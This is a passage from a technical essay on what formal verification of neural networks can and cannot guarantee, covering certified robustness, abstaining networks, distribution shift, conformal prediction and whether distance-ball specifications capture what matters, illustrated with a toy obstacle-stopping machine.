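She could also clip the readings instead of the output. LHCb's software clips its inputs, replacing any value more than five standard deviations from the average with the nearest value inside that range. If the stopping machine moved every reading to the nearest point of the box around (1.0, 0.5), the input premise would be true by construction, but the machine would stop on every reading, even when the road was empty. The rainy reading (0.9, 1.9) would become (0.9, 0.7), which scores 1.1, and an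 empty-road reading of (0.1, 0.2) would become (0.8, 0.3), which scores 1.3.

### Why robustness cannot hold everywhere

A better design cannot avoid this result. If a classifier labels every input, uses at least two labels, and has inputs that form a connected set (roughly, a set in one piece), then for any distance e > 0, however small, it provably fails to be robust within e at some input.

1. Choose an input a with one label and an input b with another.
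2. Walk from a to b through the set in steps shorter than e. If the set contains the straight line between them, dividing the line into enough equal parts will do. In a connected set of any other shape, such a walk still exists.
3. The walk starts at one label and ends at another, so at least one step must join two inputs with different labels. They are less than e apart, so the classifier is not robust within e at either of them.

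For example, the stopping machine outputs "stop" at (1.0, 0.5) and "drive on" at (0.2, 0.9), where the score is −0.5. Ten equal steps lead from the first reading to the second. Each step lowers the echo by 0.08 and raises the clutter by 0.04, a straight-line distance of about 0.09, and the score falls by 0.2. After seven steps the reading is (0.44, 0.78), which scores 0.1, and after eight it is (0.36, 0.82), which scores −0.1. With e = 0.001 the walk would take 895 steps, but one of them would still cross from "stop" to "drive on".

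The proof doesn't depend on weights, layers or training, so a better network would not help. It applies equally to a person who labels every possible picture. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes the same point, that only a degenerate model can be locally robust at every input.

A similar limit applies to digital images, even though they don't form a connected set. In an 8-bit image, each number takes one of 256 levels. Changing one number by one level at a time can turn any image into any other. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, this takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps. If the two images have different labels, at least one step changes the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, each step has a length of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a classifier that uses two labels cannot be robust at every image once e is at least 1/255. For any smaller e, every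 classifier is robust at every image, but only because no other image lies within e.

The proof fails if wide gaps separate the possible inputs into groups. A device that reads a switch as 0 or 1 can give each value its own label and be robust within 0.5 of both. Photographs of cats and of lorries may also be far apart, and one could object that the inputs near a boundary are mostly meaningless blends that no camera will ever produce. If so, nothing would be lost by leaving them out of the verified set.

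That may well be true of some tasks, but nobody can learn it from the network. Cordeiro and colleagues agree that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will meet in operation. They add that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples, which are records of observations.

For example, the stopping machine's score at (0.5, 0.9) is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. If each reading may be off by up to e, the lowest possible score is 0.1 − 3e, so the certified radius is only about 0.033. To certify an error of 0.2, as in the original box, the score must be above 0.6 for "stop" or at most −0.6 for "drive on" (provided both readings are at least 0.2). The guarantee must leave out readings that score between these limits.

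Those readings can occur in ordinary use. Suppose the machine approaches an obstacle, and the clutter stays at 0.5 while the echo grows smoothly from 0.2 to 1.0. The score rises from −0.1 to 1.5, and the guarantee leaves out every reading until the echo passes 0.55. If the obstacle instead moves out suddenly from behind a wall, the echo may jump past all of those readings. The formula for s is the same in both cases, so we can't work out from it which will happen. That depends on the obstacles and walls.

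### Networks that abstain

One of Chen and colleagues' properties avoids the decision boundary by covering only inputs that the classifier flags as malicious with high confidence, for instance above 0.98. The classifier must still flag such an input after an attacker changes any feature that is easy to alter.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson went further with GloRo Nets (short for "globally robust"), which can return an extra answer, "abstain", when an input is too near a decision boundary.

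1. The network calculates its usual scores. Call the label with the highest score j.
2. Each score i has a Lipschitz bound Kᵢ, which the engineer worked out once, before deployment. Moving the input by at most e can lower the score of j by at most Kⱼe and raise a rival's score by at most Kᵢe.
3. The network adds (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)e to every rival's score. If j is still ahead, it answers j. Otherwise it abstains.

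If the network returns j, no other class can score higher than j anywhere within e of x, so the original classifier is robust there. The stopping machine has only one score, so it can divide the size of that score by 3 and return an answer if the result is above 0.2.

This gives a theorem that, for every input x, either the network abstains or the original classifier gives the same label to every input within e of x. Nobody has to know in advance which inputs will arrive, because the network does the calculation for each one when it arrives.

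Leino and colleagues also define a global form of robustness, which requires any two inputs within e of each other to receive the same label unless the network abstains on at least one of them. Checking a radius of e/2 at each input is enough to guarantee this. If two inputs within e of each other both get labels, the point halfway between them is within e/2 of each, so the original classifier must give that point the same label as each input, and the two labels must match. The walk from "stop" to "drive on" is no longer a counterexample, because it must now pass through inputs on which the network abstains.

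The abstaining machine does better in the cases where the original one failed. The rainy reading (0.9, 1.9) scores −0.1, which gives a radius of 0.033, and the dirty sensor's reading (0.4, 1.1) scores −0.3, which gives a radius of 0.1. Both radii are below 0.2, so the machine abstains instead of driving on. This is an advantage over a guarantee for one fixed box, which covered neither reading.

The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz bounds being large enough. The original GloRo software estimated them by a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which that software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, although an attack found many adversarial examples within that distance. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this error, which could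 in any case be found mathematically.

### How much current networks can certify

Unless training keeps the Lipschitz bound small, the certified radii are useless. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph. The ordinary network's label led by 10.2, but that lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing are now the leading methods for straight-line distance. Unlike randomized smoothing, Lipschitz certificates do not depend on random draws.

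*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best recent results. Every layer of its network rotates, reflects or rearranges its inputs, or replaces some numbers with their absolute values. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz bound of 1. The certified radius is the top score's lead over the second-highest score, divided by √2. The largest version has two billion weights.

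The table compares it with two predecessors, GloRo Nets (2021) and BRONet (2025). Hu and colleagues report the BRONet figures. "Certified" means the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly, with a proof that the label is stable. All distances are straight-line.

| Data | Network | Distance | Right label | Right label and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | GloRo Net | 36/255 | 77.0 | 58.4 |
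| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | BRONet | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for larger distances | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

A distance of 36/255 is small, enough to change one number in an image by 36 levels out of 255, or 1,296 numbers by one level each. Results on CIFAR-10 have improved considerably since 2021, partly because the two later networks trained on extra artificial images, but ImageNet is still hard. Brau and colleagues know of no one who has certified a transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, at comparable distances.

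### What abstaining leaves open

The theorem does not limit how often the network abstains. Leino and colleagues point out that a network that abstains on every input satisfies their definition. The table allows only a rough estimate of the rate. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, LipNeXt labels 11.0% of the test images correctly but cannot certify them, and it mislabels another 7.3%, some of which it may certify. If it abstained whenever it could not certify its label, it would abstain on between 11.0% and 18.3% of the images. These figures describe a sample, and the rate on a foggy street could be quite different.

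*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) describes networks that abstain less often because they provide a weaker guarantee. They may certify only that the same few labels stay ranked highest, but not in what order. This suits classifying similar dog breeds better than deciding whether a car should stop or drive on.

A machine also has to do something when its network abstains. If the stopping machine stops, it has only two commands again, and the walk applies to those. It must therefore stop for one reading and drive on for a neighbouring one, both with scores close to −0.6. It still has a one-sided guarantee, that it drives on only if the original network would have driven on for every reading within 0.2. This is probably the more useful half of the guarantee, and the engineer can know a priori that it holds for every reading. But she can't know a priori that the machine will ever reach its destination,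 since a dirty enough street might keep it stopped forever.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a certified label is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. Suppose more dirt settles on the sensor in the second city, and the reading for the same obstacle falls to (0.2, 1.2). The score is −0.8 and the radius about 0.27, so instead of abstaining, the machine drives into the obstacle, even though its certificate is valid.

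The certificate would have protected the machine if the dirt had moved each reading by at most 0.2. The clean reading (1.0, 0.5) would then have been within 0.2 of the one that arrived, and a certified answer would have had to match the label for the clean reading. But the dirt moved the echo by 0.8 and the clutter by 0.7. The engineer no longer needs to know which readings will arrive, but she does need to know how far a reading can stray from what a clean sensor would have given. At LHCb, Delaney and colleagues chose their Lipschitz bounds partly to suit the detector's expected resolution, which nobody can work out from a network's weights.

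## Distribution shift and guarantees that rest on samples

Engineers usually try to certify each input in a sample and publish the share they certify, such as LipNeXt's 81.7% on CIFAR-10. They rarely claim that every input the network will receive lies in the verified set. The published share supports a weaker input premise, that most inputs will lie in the verified set, but only if the sample resembles the inputs the network receives in use.

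### Certified accuracy as a measurement

This share is usually called certified accuracy. Mislabelled inputs and abstentions both count as failures, as in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). Each certificate is a theorem. Given a list of 10,000 labelled images, the claim that 9,500 of them have certificates is mathematical too. But the buyer of a network cares about images that are not on the list.

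Hoeffding's inequality provides the usual link. Suppose the n inputs in the sample are independent draws from one distribution, and p is the share of that whole distribution for which certification would succeed. The probability that the measured share differs from p by t or more is then at most

2e^(−2nt²),

where e is the constant 2.718. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives t ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If certification succeeds for 95% of the sample, the engineers can therefore be 95% confident that p lies between 93.6% and 96.4%.

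The inequality is a theorem that holds for every network and every distribution, but applying it requires premises about what people did. They must have drawn the inputs independently and fixed the network before looking at the sample. If they tried 100 networks on the same 10,000 images and published the best result, the margin would have to cover all 100 at once, which widens it to 2.0 points. An outsider cannot tell from the published 95% whether they met these conditions. Also, p describes only the distribution the sample came from, so the figure applies in deployment only if the inputs there come from the same distribution.

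### When the inputs change

Suppose the makers of the stopping machine collect 10,000 readings in spring, when it rains 10% of the time. Certification succeeds for 99% of the dry readings and 59% of the rainy ones, or 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 95% overall. In autumn it rains 20% of the time. If nothing else changes, the certified share falls to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.59 = 91%.

The makers can work this out only because they know how often it rains and how well the machine does in each kind of weather. Someone who knows less needs a general measure of how far two distributions differ. The total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. It is 0.1 between spring and autumn, provided that rainy and dry readings never coincide, because the probability of rain rises by 0.1 and no other event's probability changes by more. *Conformal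 Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition. If each draw from one distribution is paired with a draw from the other so that as many pairs as possible are identical, the distance is the share of pairs that differ.

A shift of 0.1 can lower the probability of any event, including successful certification, by at most 0.1, so the lower bound of 93.6% falls to about 83.6%. This is well below the 91% in the rain example because it allows for the worst case, in which the network fails on every replaced input.

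The formula for s does not determine how often it rains in autumn, and no theorem about any other network would supply the 0.1 either. The only limit known a priori is that total variation distance never exceeds 1, which gives a floor of zero.

Total variation can also be 1, its maximum, even when every image changes only slightly. A new camera that makes every image one level brighter, for example, may never produce an image identical to one from the old camera. But if each image moves by no more than the certified distance and keeps its true label, the network still gives the right label to every image whose original had a certificate.

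The measure that Aolaritei and colleagues use handles both kinds of change. It allows every input to move by up to a distance e and a share ρ of the inputs to be replaced by anything. A network with a certified accuracy of at least 93.6% at distance e then labels at least 93.6% − ρ of the shifted inputs correctly, as long as the small movements don't change the true labels. With ρ = 0.1 this is 83.6% again, but it now holds even if every image has changed a little. I think this is the best argument for certificates under distribution shift. An engineer who relies on it has to justify the values of e and ρ, which depend on facts about cameras and streets.

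### Bounds on the worst distribution

Other researchers have proved bounds on a network's average performance over every distribution within a stated distance of the sampled one. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measure the change by what it costs to turn one distribution into the other. Moving an input z₀ to z has a cost c(z, z₀), such as the squared distance between them, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of rearranging the first distribution into the second. Let ℓ(z) be the loss at z, a number that is larger the worse the network does there. For any γ ≥ 0, the average loss in every distribution within a distance ρ is at most

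γρ + the average of φ(z₀),

where φ(z₀) is the largest value of ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀) over all z. The proof is short. By the definition of φ, the loss at z is never more than φ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀), and the average cost is at most ρ.

Suppose the stopping machine's readings of obstacles have an average score of 1.5, and let the loss be −s. Suppose also that dirt and wear move the readings by a root-mean-square distance of 0.2, so that ρ = 0.04. With the best choice of γ, about 5.6, the bound guarantees that the average score stays above 1.05, but a few readings could still score below 0.

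When the bound is computed from a sample instead of the whole distribution, it needs an extra term for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues warn that this term may make the bound too large for security-critical use, and they left the term out when they plotted their certificates against measured losses. Their method also requires a smooth loss, because φ can be very hard to compute for networks with ReLUs.

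Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, assume much less about the network. They need only a loss with an upper limit, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance h. For two lists of probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, h² is 1 minus the sum of the terms √(pᵢqᵢ). If the failure rate is r in the sampled distribution, then in any distribution within h of it (for h not too large) the failure rate is at most

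r + 2(1 − h²)√(h²(2 − h²)) √(r(1 − r)) + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2r).

Between spring and autumn, h² = 1 − √(0.1 × 0.2) − √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.01, so h is about 0.1. For a failure rate of 6.4%, the formula gives 14.9%, so the floor is about 85%, slightly better than the 83.6% from total variation.

One of their experiments shows that this caution is warranted. They coloured the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, trained a classifier to separate the two groups, and then tested it on digits with the colours swapped. The classifier had learned to go by colour, so it was perfect on digits with the original colours and failed on the swapped ones. If a tenth of the digits in a mixture have swapped colours, and a classifier gets all of those wrong and all the others right, its failure rate is 10%. With r = 0 and h² = 1 − √0.9, the formula also gives exactly 10%, so nobody could lower the bound in such a case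 without knowing more about the shift.

Weber and colleagues' theorem covers every distribution within a Hellinger distance h, but the user has to supply h. They acknowledge that estimating this distance from data is still largely an open problem.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of labels instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, say 90%.

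1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that played no part in training. Give each a score for how badly its true label fits the network's output.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, return every label that scores no more than the threshold.

The guarantee holds if the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%. The argument works for any network, although a poor one will return large sets.

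The 90% is an average over inputs. If it rains a tenth of the time, coverage (the share of sets that contain the true label) could be 95% in dry weather and only 45% in rain. In autumn, if it rained twice as often, coverage would fall to 85%. A guarantee for each input separately would avoid this. But *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that, for continuous inputs, any method that provides such a guarantee for every distribution must return intervals of infinite average length.

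Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction for covariate shift, in which the inputs become more or less frequent but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. The correction weights each example by its input's new frequency divided by its old one. In the autumn example, a rainy reading would get a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and a dry one a weight of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. With the right weights, the 90% guarantee holds again. Weighting can't help with inputs that never occurred before, since there are no examples of them to weight.

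They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data by a known formula to create the shift. Across 5,000 trials with a target of 90%, average coverage was 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, and using weights estimated from unlabelled test inputs raised it to 91.0%. In practice nobody knows the true weights, so somebody has to collect inputs from the new setting to estimate them.

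More recent experiments use naturally occurring shifts. The iWildCam data consist of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and a network trained on some locations has to recognise animals at others, with different cameras and light. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that coverage fell by roughly 10% there without a correction. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), each of 30 trials used 20 of the original locations and 20 new ones, with a target coverage of 80%. Uncorrected sets fell significantly short on average, while the weighted methods, which had access to inputs from the new locations, stayed close to 80%.

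Natural shifts don't always reduce coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that coverage held up on four further data sets, including online comments about different demographic groups, product reviews by new users at later dates, and income data with training examples from people under 50 and test examples from older people. The study links this to how evenly the models relied on their input features. A test based on that idea correctly identified as safe seven of eight tasks on which coverage held up.

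All three studies measured coverage, so their figures do not carry over to certified accuracy, which may fall more or less than coverage under the same shift. But both are proportions of a sample, and the certificates don't guarantee that either proportion will hold after a shift. Every existing certificate can remain valid while the network receives a stream of new inputs that have no certificates.

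### Labels from one place and inputs from another

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved limits on what a learning algorithm can do without labels from the new setting. The algorithm receives labelled examples from one distribution, the source, and unlabelled inputs from another, the target. It must produce a classifier that does well on the target.

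In a small example, the source inputs are the odd hundredths 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, all with the label 0, and the target inputs are the even hundredths from 0.02 to 1.00. The two sets alternate, so the shares of source and target inputs in any interval differ by at most 0.02. No input occurs in both, so a single labelling rule can cover both however the target inputs are labelled, and the condition for covariate shift holds. The target inputs could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the algorithm would receive exactly the same data in either case. Whatever classifier it produces, its error rates on the target inputs in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it is wrong on at least half of them.

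Ben-David and colleagues consider three conditions that might make learning possible:

- covariate shift, which means that the labelling rule stays the same;
- similar inputs, as measured by a distance suited to the classifiers in use, such as the difference on intervals above;
- the existence of one classifier, from the family the algorithm may choose from, that does well on both distributions.

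"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" considers three conditions: covariate shift (each input has the same label probabilities in the training and target distributions), similar input distributions, and the existence of a joint classifier with low error on both distributions. The paper proves that covariate shift together with either one of the other two is not enough to guarantee successful learning. For any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a labelling on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of at least 50%. Earlier work had shown that the last two conditions together are enough, but whether a good joint classifier exists depends on the target's labels, which the algorithm never receives.

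These theorems are about learning a classifier, but the buyer of a verified network wants to check an existing one. The example also applies to checking. A fixed network that always answers 0 is always right in one world and always wrong in the other, and an inspector who has only the source labels and the target inputs has the same evidence in both.

One fair objection is that real labels do not alternate like this. If inputs 0.01 apart always had the same true label, the labels at the odd hundredths would determine the labels at the even ones. Such an assumption is often reasonable for photographs, and anyone who asks for local robustness already makes it. But it is a claim about the things in the photographs, not about the network. It may also be too weak. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions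 are related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where unlabelled target inputs provably help and can make up most of the examples.

### What a shift detector can establish

Since unlabelled inputs are easy to collect, engineers often run a program that compares recent inputs with the original sample and raises an alarm if they differ. The simplest such detector tracks one feature. Suppose the stopping machine counts readings with high clutter, which made up 10% of the spring sample, and finds 200 among its last 1,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share is now between 15.7% and 24.3% at 95% confidence, so the weather has changed. With 20 among the last 100, the margin would be 13.6 points, and 10% would still be possible. The detector therefore needs time to gather enough readings, and the machine continues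 to meet obstacles while it does.

A more general way to detect shift is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which is also one of the ways Tibshirani and colleagues estimated their weights. If the two kinds are equally common and the best possible classifier is right with probability a, the total variation distance between the inputs is 2a − 1. So if some classifier is right 55% of the time on fresh inputs, the distance is at least 0.1. But a classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't show that the distance is small, because it may have missed the difference. A classifier that looks only at intervals, for example, would miss the difference between the odd and even hundredths, where the distance is 1. This method can therefore show that a shift is large, but relying on the floor of 83.6% requires evidence that the shift is small.

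Engineers can sometimes measure what they want directly instead of using the general distance. Some networks, like the GloRo Nets, abstain near decision boundaries without needing labels, so engineers can count abstentions on 10,000 unlabeled inputs from the new city. If those inputs are a fair sample of that city, the count gives the abstention rate there to within 1.4 percentage points. It doesn't measure how many of the certified answers are correct.

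The correct labels can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a country starts to allow right turns at red lights. The correct answer to "may the car turn right?" changes, but the cameras record the same images as before, so a detector that compares images will find no difference. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound on the error of a classifier trained in one place and used in another. The bound includes one term for the total variation distance between the input distributions and another for the difference between the two labelling rules. Inputs alone can provide evidence about only the first term.

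Acting on a detector's alarm can make things worse. In a pair of examples by Ben-David and colleagues, with the numbers rounded here, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 have the label 0, and the rest have the label 1. The classifier must answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only for inputs above 0.9. Now all the inputs move into the range above 0.9. An engineer who notices this and retrains with more weight on similar examples will shift the cut-off to 1, so the classifier will answer 1 for everything. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the labels in that range are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have changed to 0. The inputs are identical in both cases, so no detector that uses only inputs could show her whether to retrain.

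### The next input

Even if no detector has found a shift, and a team has checked last month's labels by hand and found them all correct, it does not follow that the next input will resemble the earlier ones. This is the problem of induction, which Paulson introduces with Bertrand Russell's chicken. The farmer feeds the chicken every day of its life until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken's evidence was extensive and accurate, but it didn't entail anything about the last morning.

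Doubling the sample from 10,000 to 20,000 narrows Hoeffding's margin from 1.4 points to about 1.0, but the guarantee still depends on the premise that tomorrow's inputs will come from the same distribution. The engineers could test that premise by comparing this year's inputs with last year's, but they would then need the further premise that a distribution that stayed the same for a year will stay the same for another day.

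An engineer who knows of no difference between the calibration examples and the next input can't conclude from this that they are exchangeable. Her ignorance may give her an a priori reason to set her expectations by treating every ordering as equally probable. But if the autumn is wetter than the spring, her 90% sets will have a coverage of 85% however reasonable those expectations were. Her threshold also comes from 99 labelled observations, so the guarantee would be partly empirical even if exchangeability could be known a priori.

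The usual reply is that all of science and engineering faces the same problem. Paulson points out that however accurate a model of the planets is today, it could fail tomorrow. Steel might also lose its strength overnight, but nobody closes a bridge for that reason. If the problem of induction were a reason to reject certified networks, it would be an equally good reason to reject the bridge.

This is right, and it refutes any complaint that verified networks have a special defect because their guarantees rest on samples. But it defends those guarantees as good empirical knowledge, not as a priori knowledge.

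The comparison also makes the networks' guarantees look slightly better supported than they are. People expect the sun to rise partly because it always has, but also, Paulson notes, because they have an elaborate theory that predicts eclipses with great accuracy. There is also a theory that explains the strength of steel. No comparable theory predicts what will appear in front of a camera on a city street next year, which depends on the weather, roadworks, new kinds of vehicle and what people choose to wear. An engineer who certified 95% of last year's images therefore has a sound estimate for last year, but has good reason to take another sample before applying that figure to later images.

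## Whether the verified property is the one that matters

Suppose the chip computes s correctly and every reading lies in the box around (1.0, 0.5). The machine will stop every time, including on the railway crossing, where it shouldn't. The engineer therefore needs the specification premise that "stop" is the correct command in every situation that produces a reading in the box. For a network that labels photographs, the corresponding premise is that the label is correct for every image in the verified set. A verifier can prove that the network assigns the same label throughout the set, but that proof doesn't establish the premise.

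### Why verifiers use distance balls

A buyer wants the network to give the same label to all images that show the same thing. A verifier needs a formula for that set of images, but nobody has one. The usual substitute is a ball containing every image within a distance e of a given photograph, which has the same simple definition whatever the photograph shows. *FAME* (2026) describes such a ball as a model of imperceptible noise, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) justifies it by citing sensor noise and errors in uncleaned data. Cordeiro and colleagues classify local robustness as a geometric property, defined without reference to what the data mean.

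The ball around an image can leave out other images that show the same thing. Take a white vertical line on a black background, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving it one pixel to the left changes 20 pixels from 1 to 0 and another 20 from 0 to 1, so the straight-line distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3. A new camera that raises each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by 0.05 moves the image by 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 certificates at 36/255 cover a distance of only about 0.14. Rotating a picture slightly or adding fog can also move it much further than that without changing what it shows.

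A ball can also include images that show something different from the one at its center. In the box with e = 0.4 around (1.0, 0.5), the stopping machine's lowest score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the proof succeeds there too. This larger box contains the reading (0.6, 0.9). If a hedge beside an empty road produces that reading, the machine should drive on, but the theorem implies that a working chip will command a stop, so the larger certified radius guarantees a mistake.

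### Digits that change inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a certified network wrongly kept the same answer when pictures were altered to show something else. They call these altered pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer even though the picture still shows the same thing.

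They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. At the time it was the only image collection on which anyone could train networks to withstand large changes. They made most of their altered images automatically:

1. Take a test image, say of a 1, and choose a different digit as the target, such as a 7.
2. Rotate the training images of the target digit by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and stretch or resize them. Pick the version closest to the test image.
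3. Move every pixel of the test image towards that version, but by no more than e.

They made 100 images this way with e = 0.3 and 100 with e = 0.4. One of them also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. With e = 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations succeeded. With e = 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. In a separate test that limited the number of altered pixels instead, 55 of 100 alterations succeeded, and these changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

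Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had certified at e = 0.4 on the images made with the same radius. The certificates established that, for at least 87% of the MNIST test images, this network gives the original label to every image in the ball. The network kept the original label for 96% of the automatically altered images, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them (60% in the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the handmade ones, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

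Training for robustness made this problem worse. On images that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network matched the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never matched it.

Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof for the certified network is mathematically correct. The mistake was to assume that a ball of radius 0.4 contains only pictures of the same digit, which they discovered by showing pictures to people. Their own method relies on a similar assumption, that small rotations and shifts preserve a digit's label. They describe this as known a priori, yet they checked it with people too and left out any image for which it was false. The check was sensible, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9, and the angle at which people stop seeing a 6 can't be derived from the definition of a rotation.

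One remedy is a smaller radius, since a change of 0.4 can turn a black pixel mid-grey, but a smaller ball also excludes more harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a goldfinch photograph. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the picture by a straight-line distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any ball centred on the photograph that contains the noisy picture therefore also contains the pineapple picture.

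A better measure of distance might avoid this, such as an aligned distance, under which every picture is closer to all pictures with the same true label than to any picture with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance, anyone could keep one example of each digit and correctly label a new picture by its nearest example. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, anyone could define the distance between two pictures as 0 if they get the same label and 1 otherwise.

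The standard this result sets for a distance is stricter than a certificate needs, because a sufficiently small ball may be safe even if the distance is badly aligned elsewhere. How small the ball must be still depends on human vision. Tramèr and colleagues report that other researchers had reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 by changing each number in an image by no more than 25/255.

### Sets built from fog, patches and learned images

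Another approach is to describe the changes that matter and verify the network against those. Suppose fog of thickness r, from 0 to 1, weakens the stopping machine's echo by 0.3r and raises the clutter by 0.8r. The clean reading (1.0, 0.5) becomes (1 − 0.3r, 0.5 + 0.8r), and the score becomes

2(1 − 0.3r) − (0.5 + 0.8r) = 1.5 − 1.4r.

This is at least 0.1, so the machine stops in any fog up to the thickest. No certified box around the clean reading could have shown this, because the thickest fog gives the reading (0.7, 1.3), and any box that includes it must have e of at least 0.8. Such a box also contains (0.2, 1.3), where the score is −0.9.

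Verifiers have handled geometric changes such as rotation similarly, with the angle in place of r. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that such sets are handcrafted and suit only changes that a simple formula can describe. For more realistic shifts, it uses a generative model, a network that produces images. The verified set consists of the images this model can produce, so the theorem is about the classifier and the generative model together. Earlier work on verifying generative models assumed they were piecewise linear, like ReLU networks, which excluded the best ones. The 2025 method also handles networks built from sigmoids, which are smooth and S-shaped. The same work mentions that Xie and colleagues put classifiers into the specification itself, so a rule might require, for instance, that the car brake whenever a second network recognises a stop sign.

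More recent work has verified networks against other sets of perturbations. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) covers attackers who can alter a small region of an image, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) covers networks that transmit the meaning of a message instead of every bit. Its set contains all the interference a given generator network can produce within a power limit. The method represents the generator as a list of constraints, as exact verifiers do with a classifier.

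These sets come closer than a ball to what people care about, but they need more evidence. The figures 0.3 and 0.8 in the fog example would have to come from measurements in fog. If the thickest fog raised the clutter by 1.0, the score would be 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the machine would drive on. A learned generator depends on the photographs used to train it, and somebody has to check that its fog is realistic and that it can produce the kinds that occur. A classifier used as a specification may have the same faults as the network it is used to check.

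### What the numbers stand for

The oldest benchmark for neural network verification, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. It receives five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft, and returns one of five pieces of advice. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the engineers who designed the system wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network does not return "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An aviation expert can judge that property without knowing anything about neural networks.

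A network rarely receives quantities in the units people use, because training works best when a program first rescales them. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about the rescaled numbers with a claim about the original quantities the "embedding gap". Their example is a car in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. They want to prove that the car stays on the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

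Let x be the current sensor reading, y the previous one, both in metres from the centre of the road, and c the change in sideways velocity that the network commands. The network has to satisfy

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

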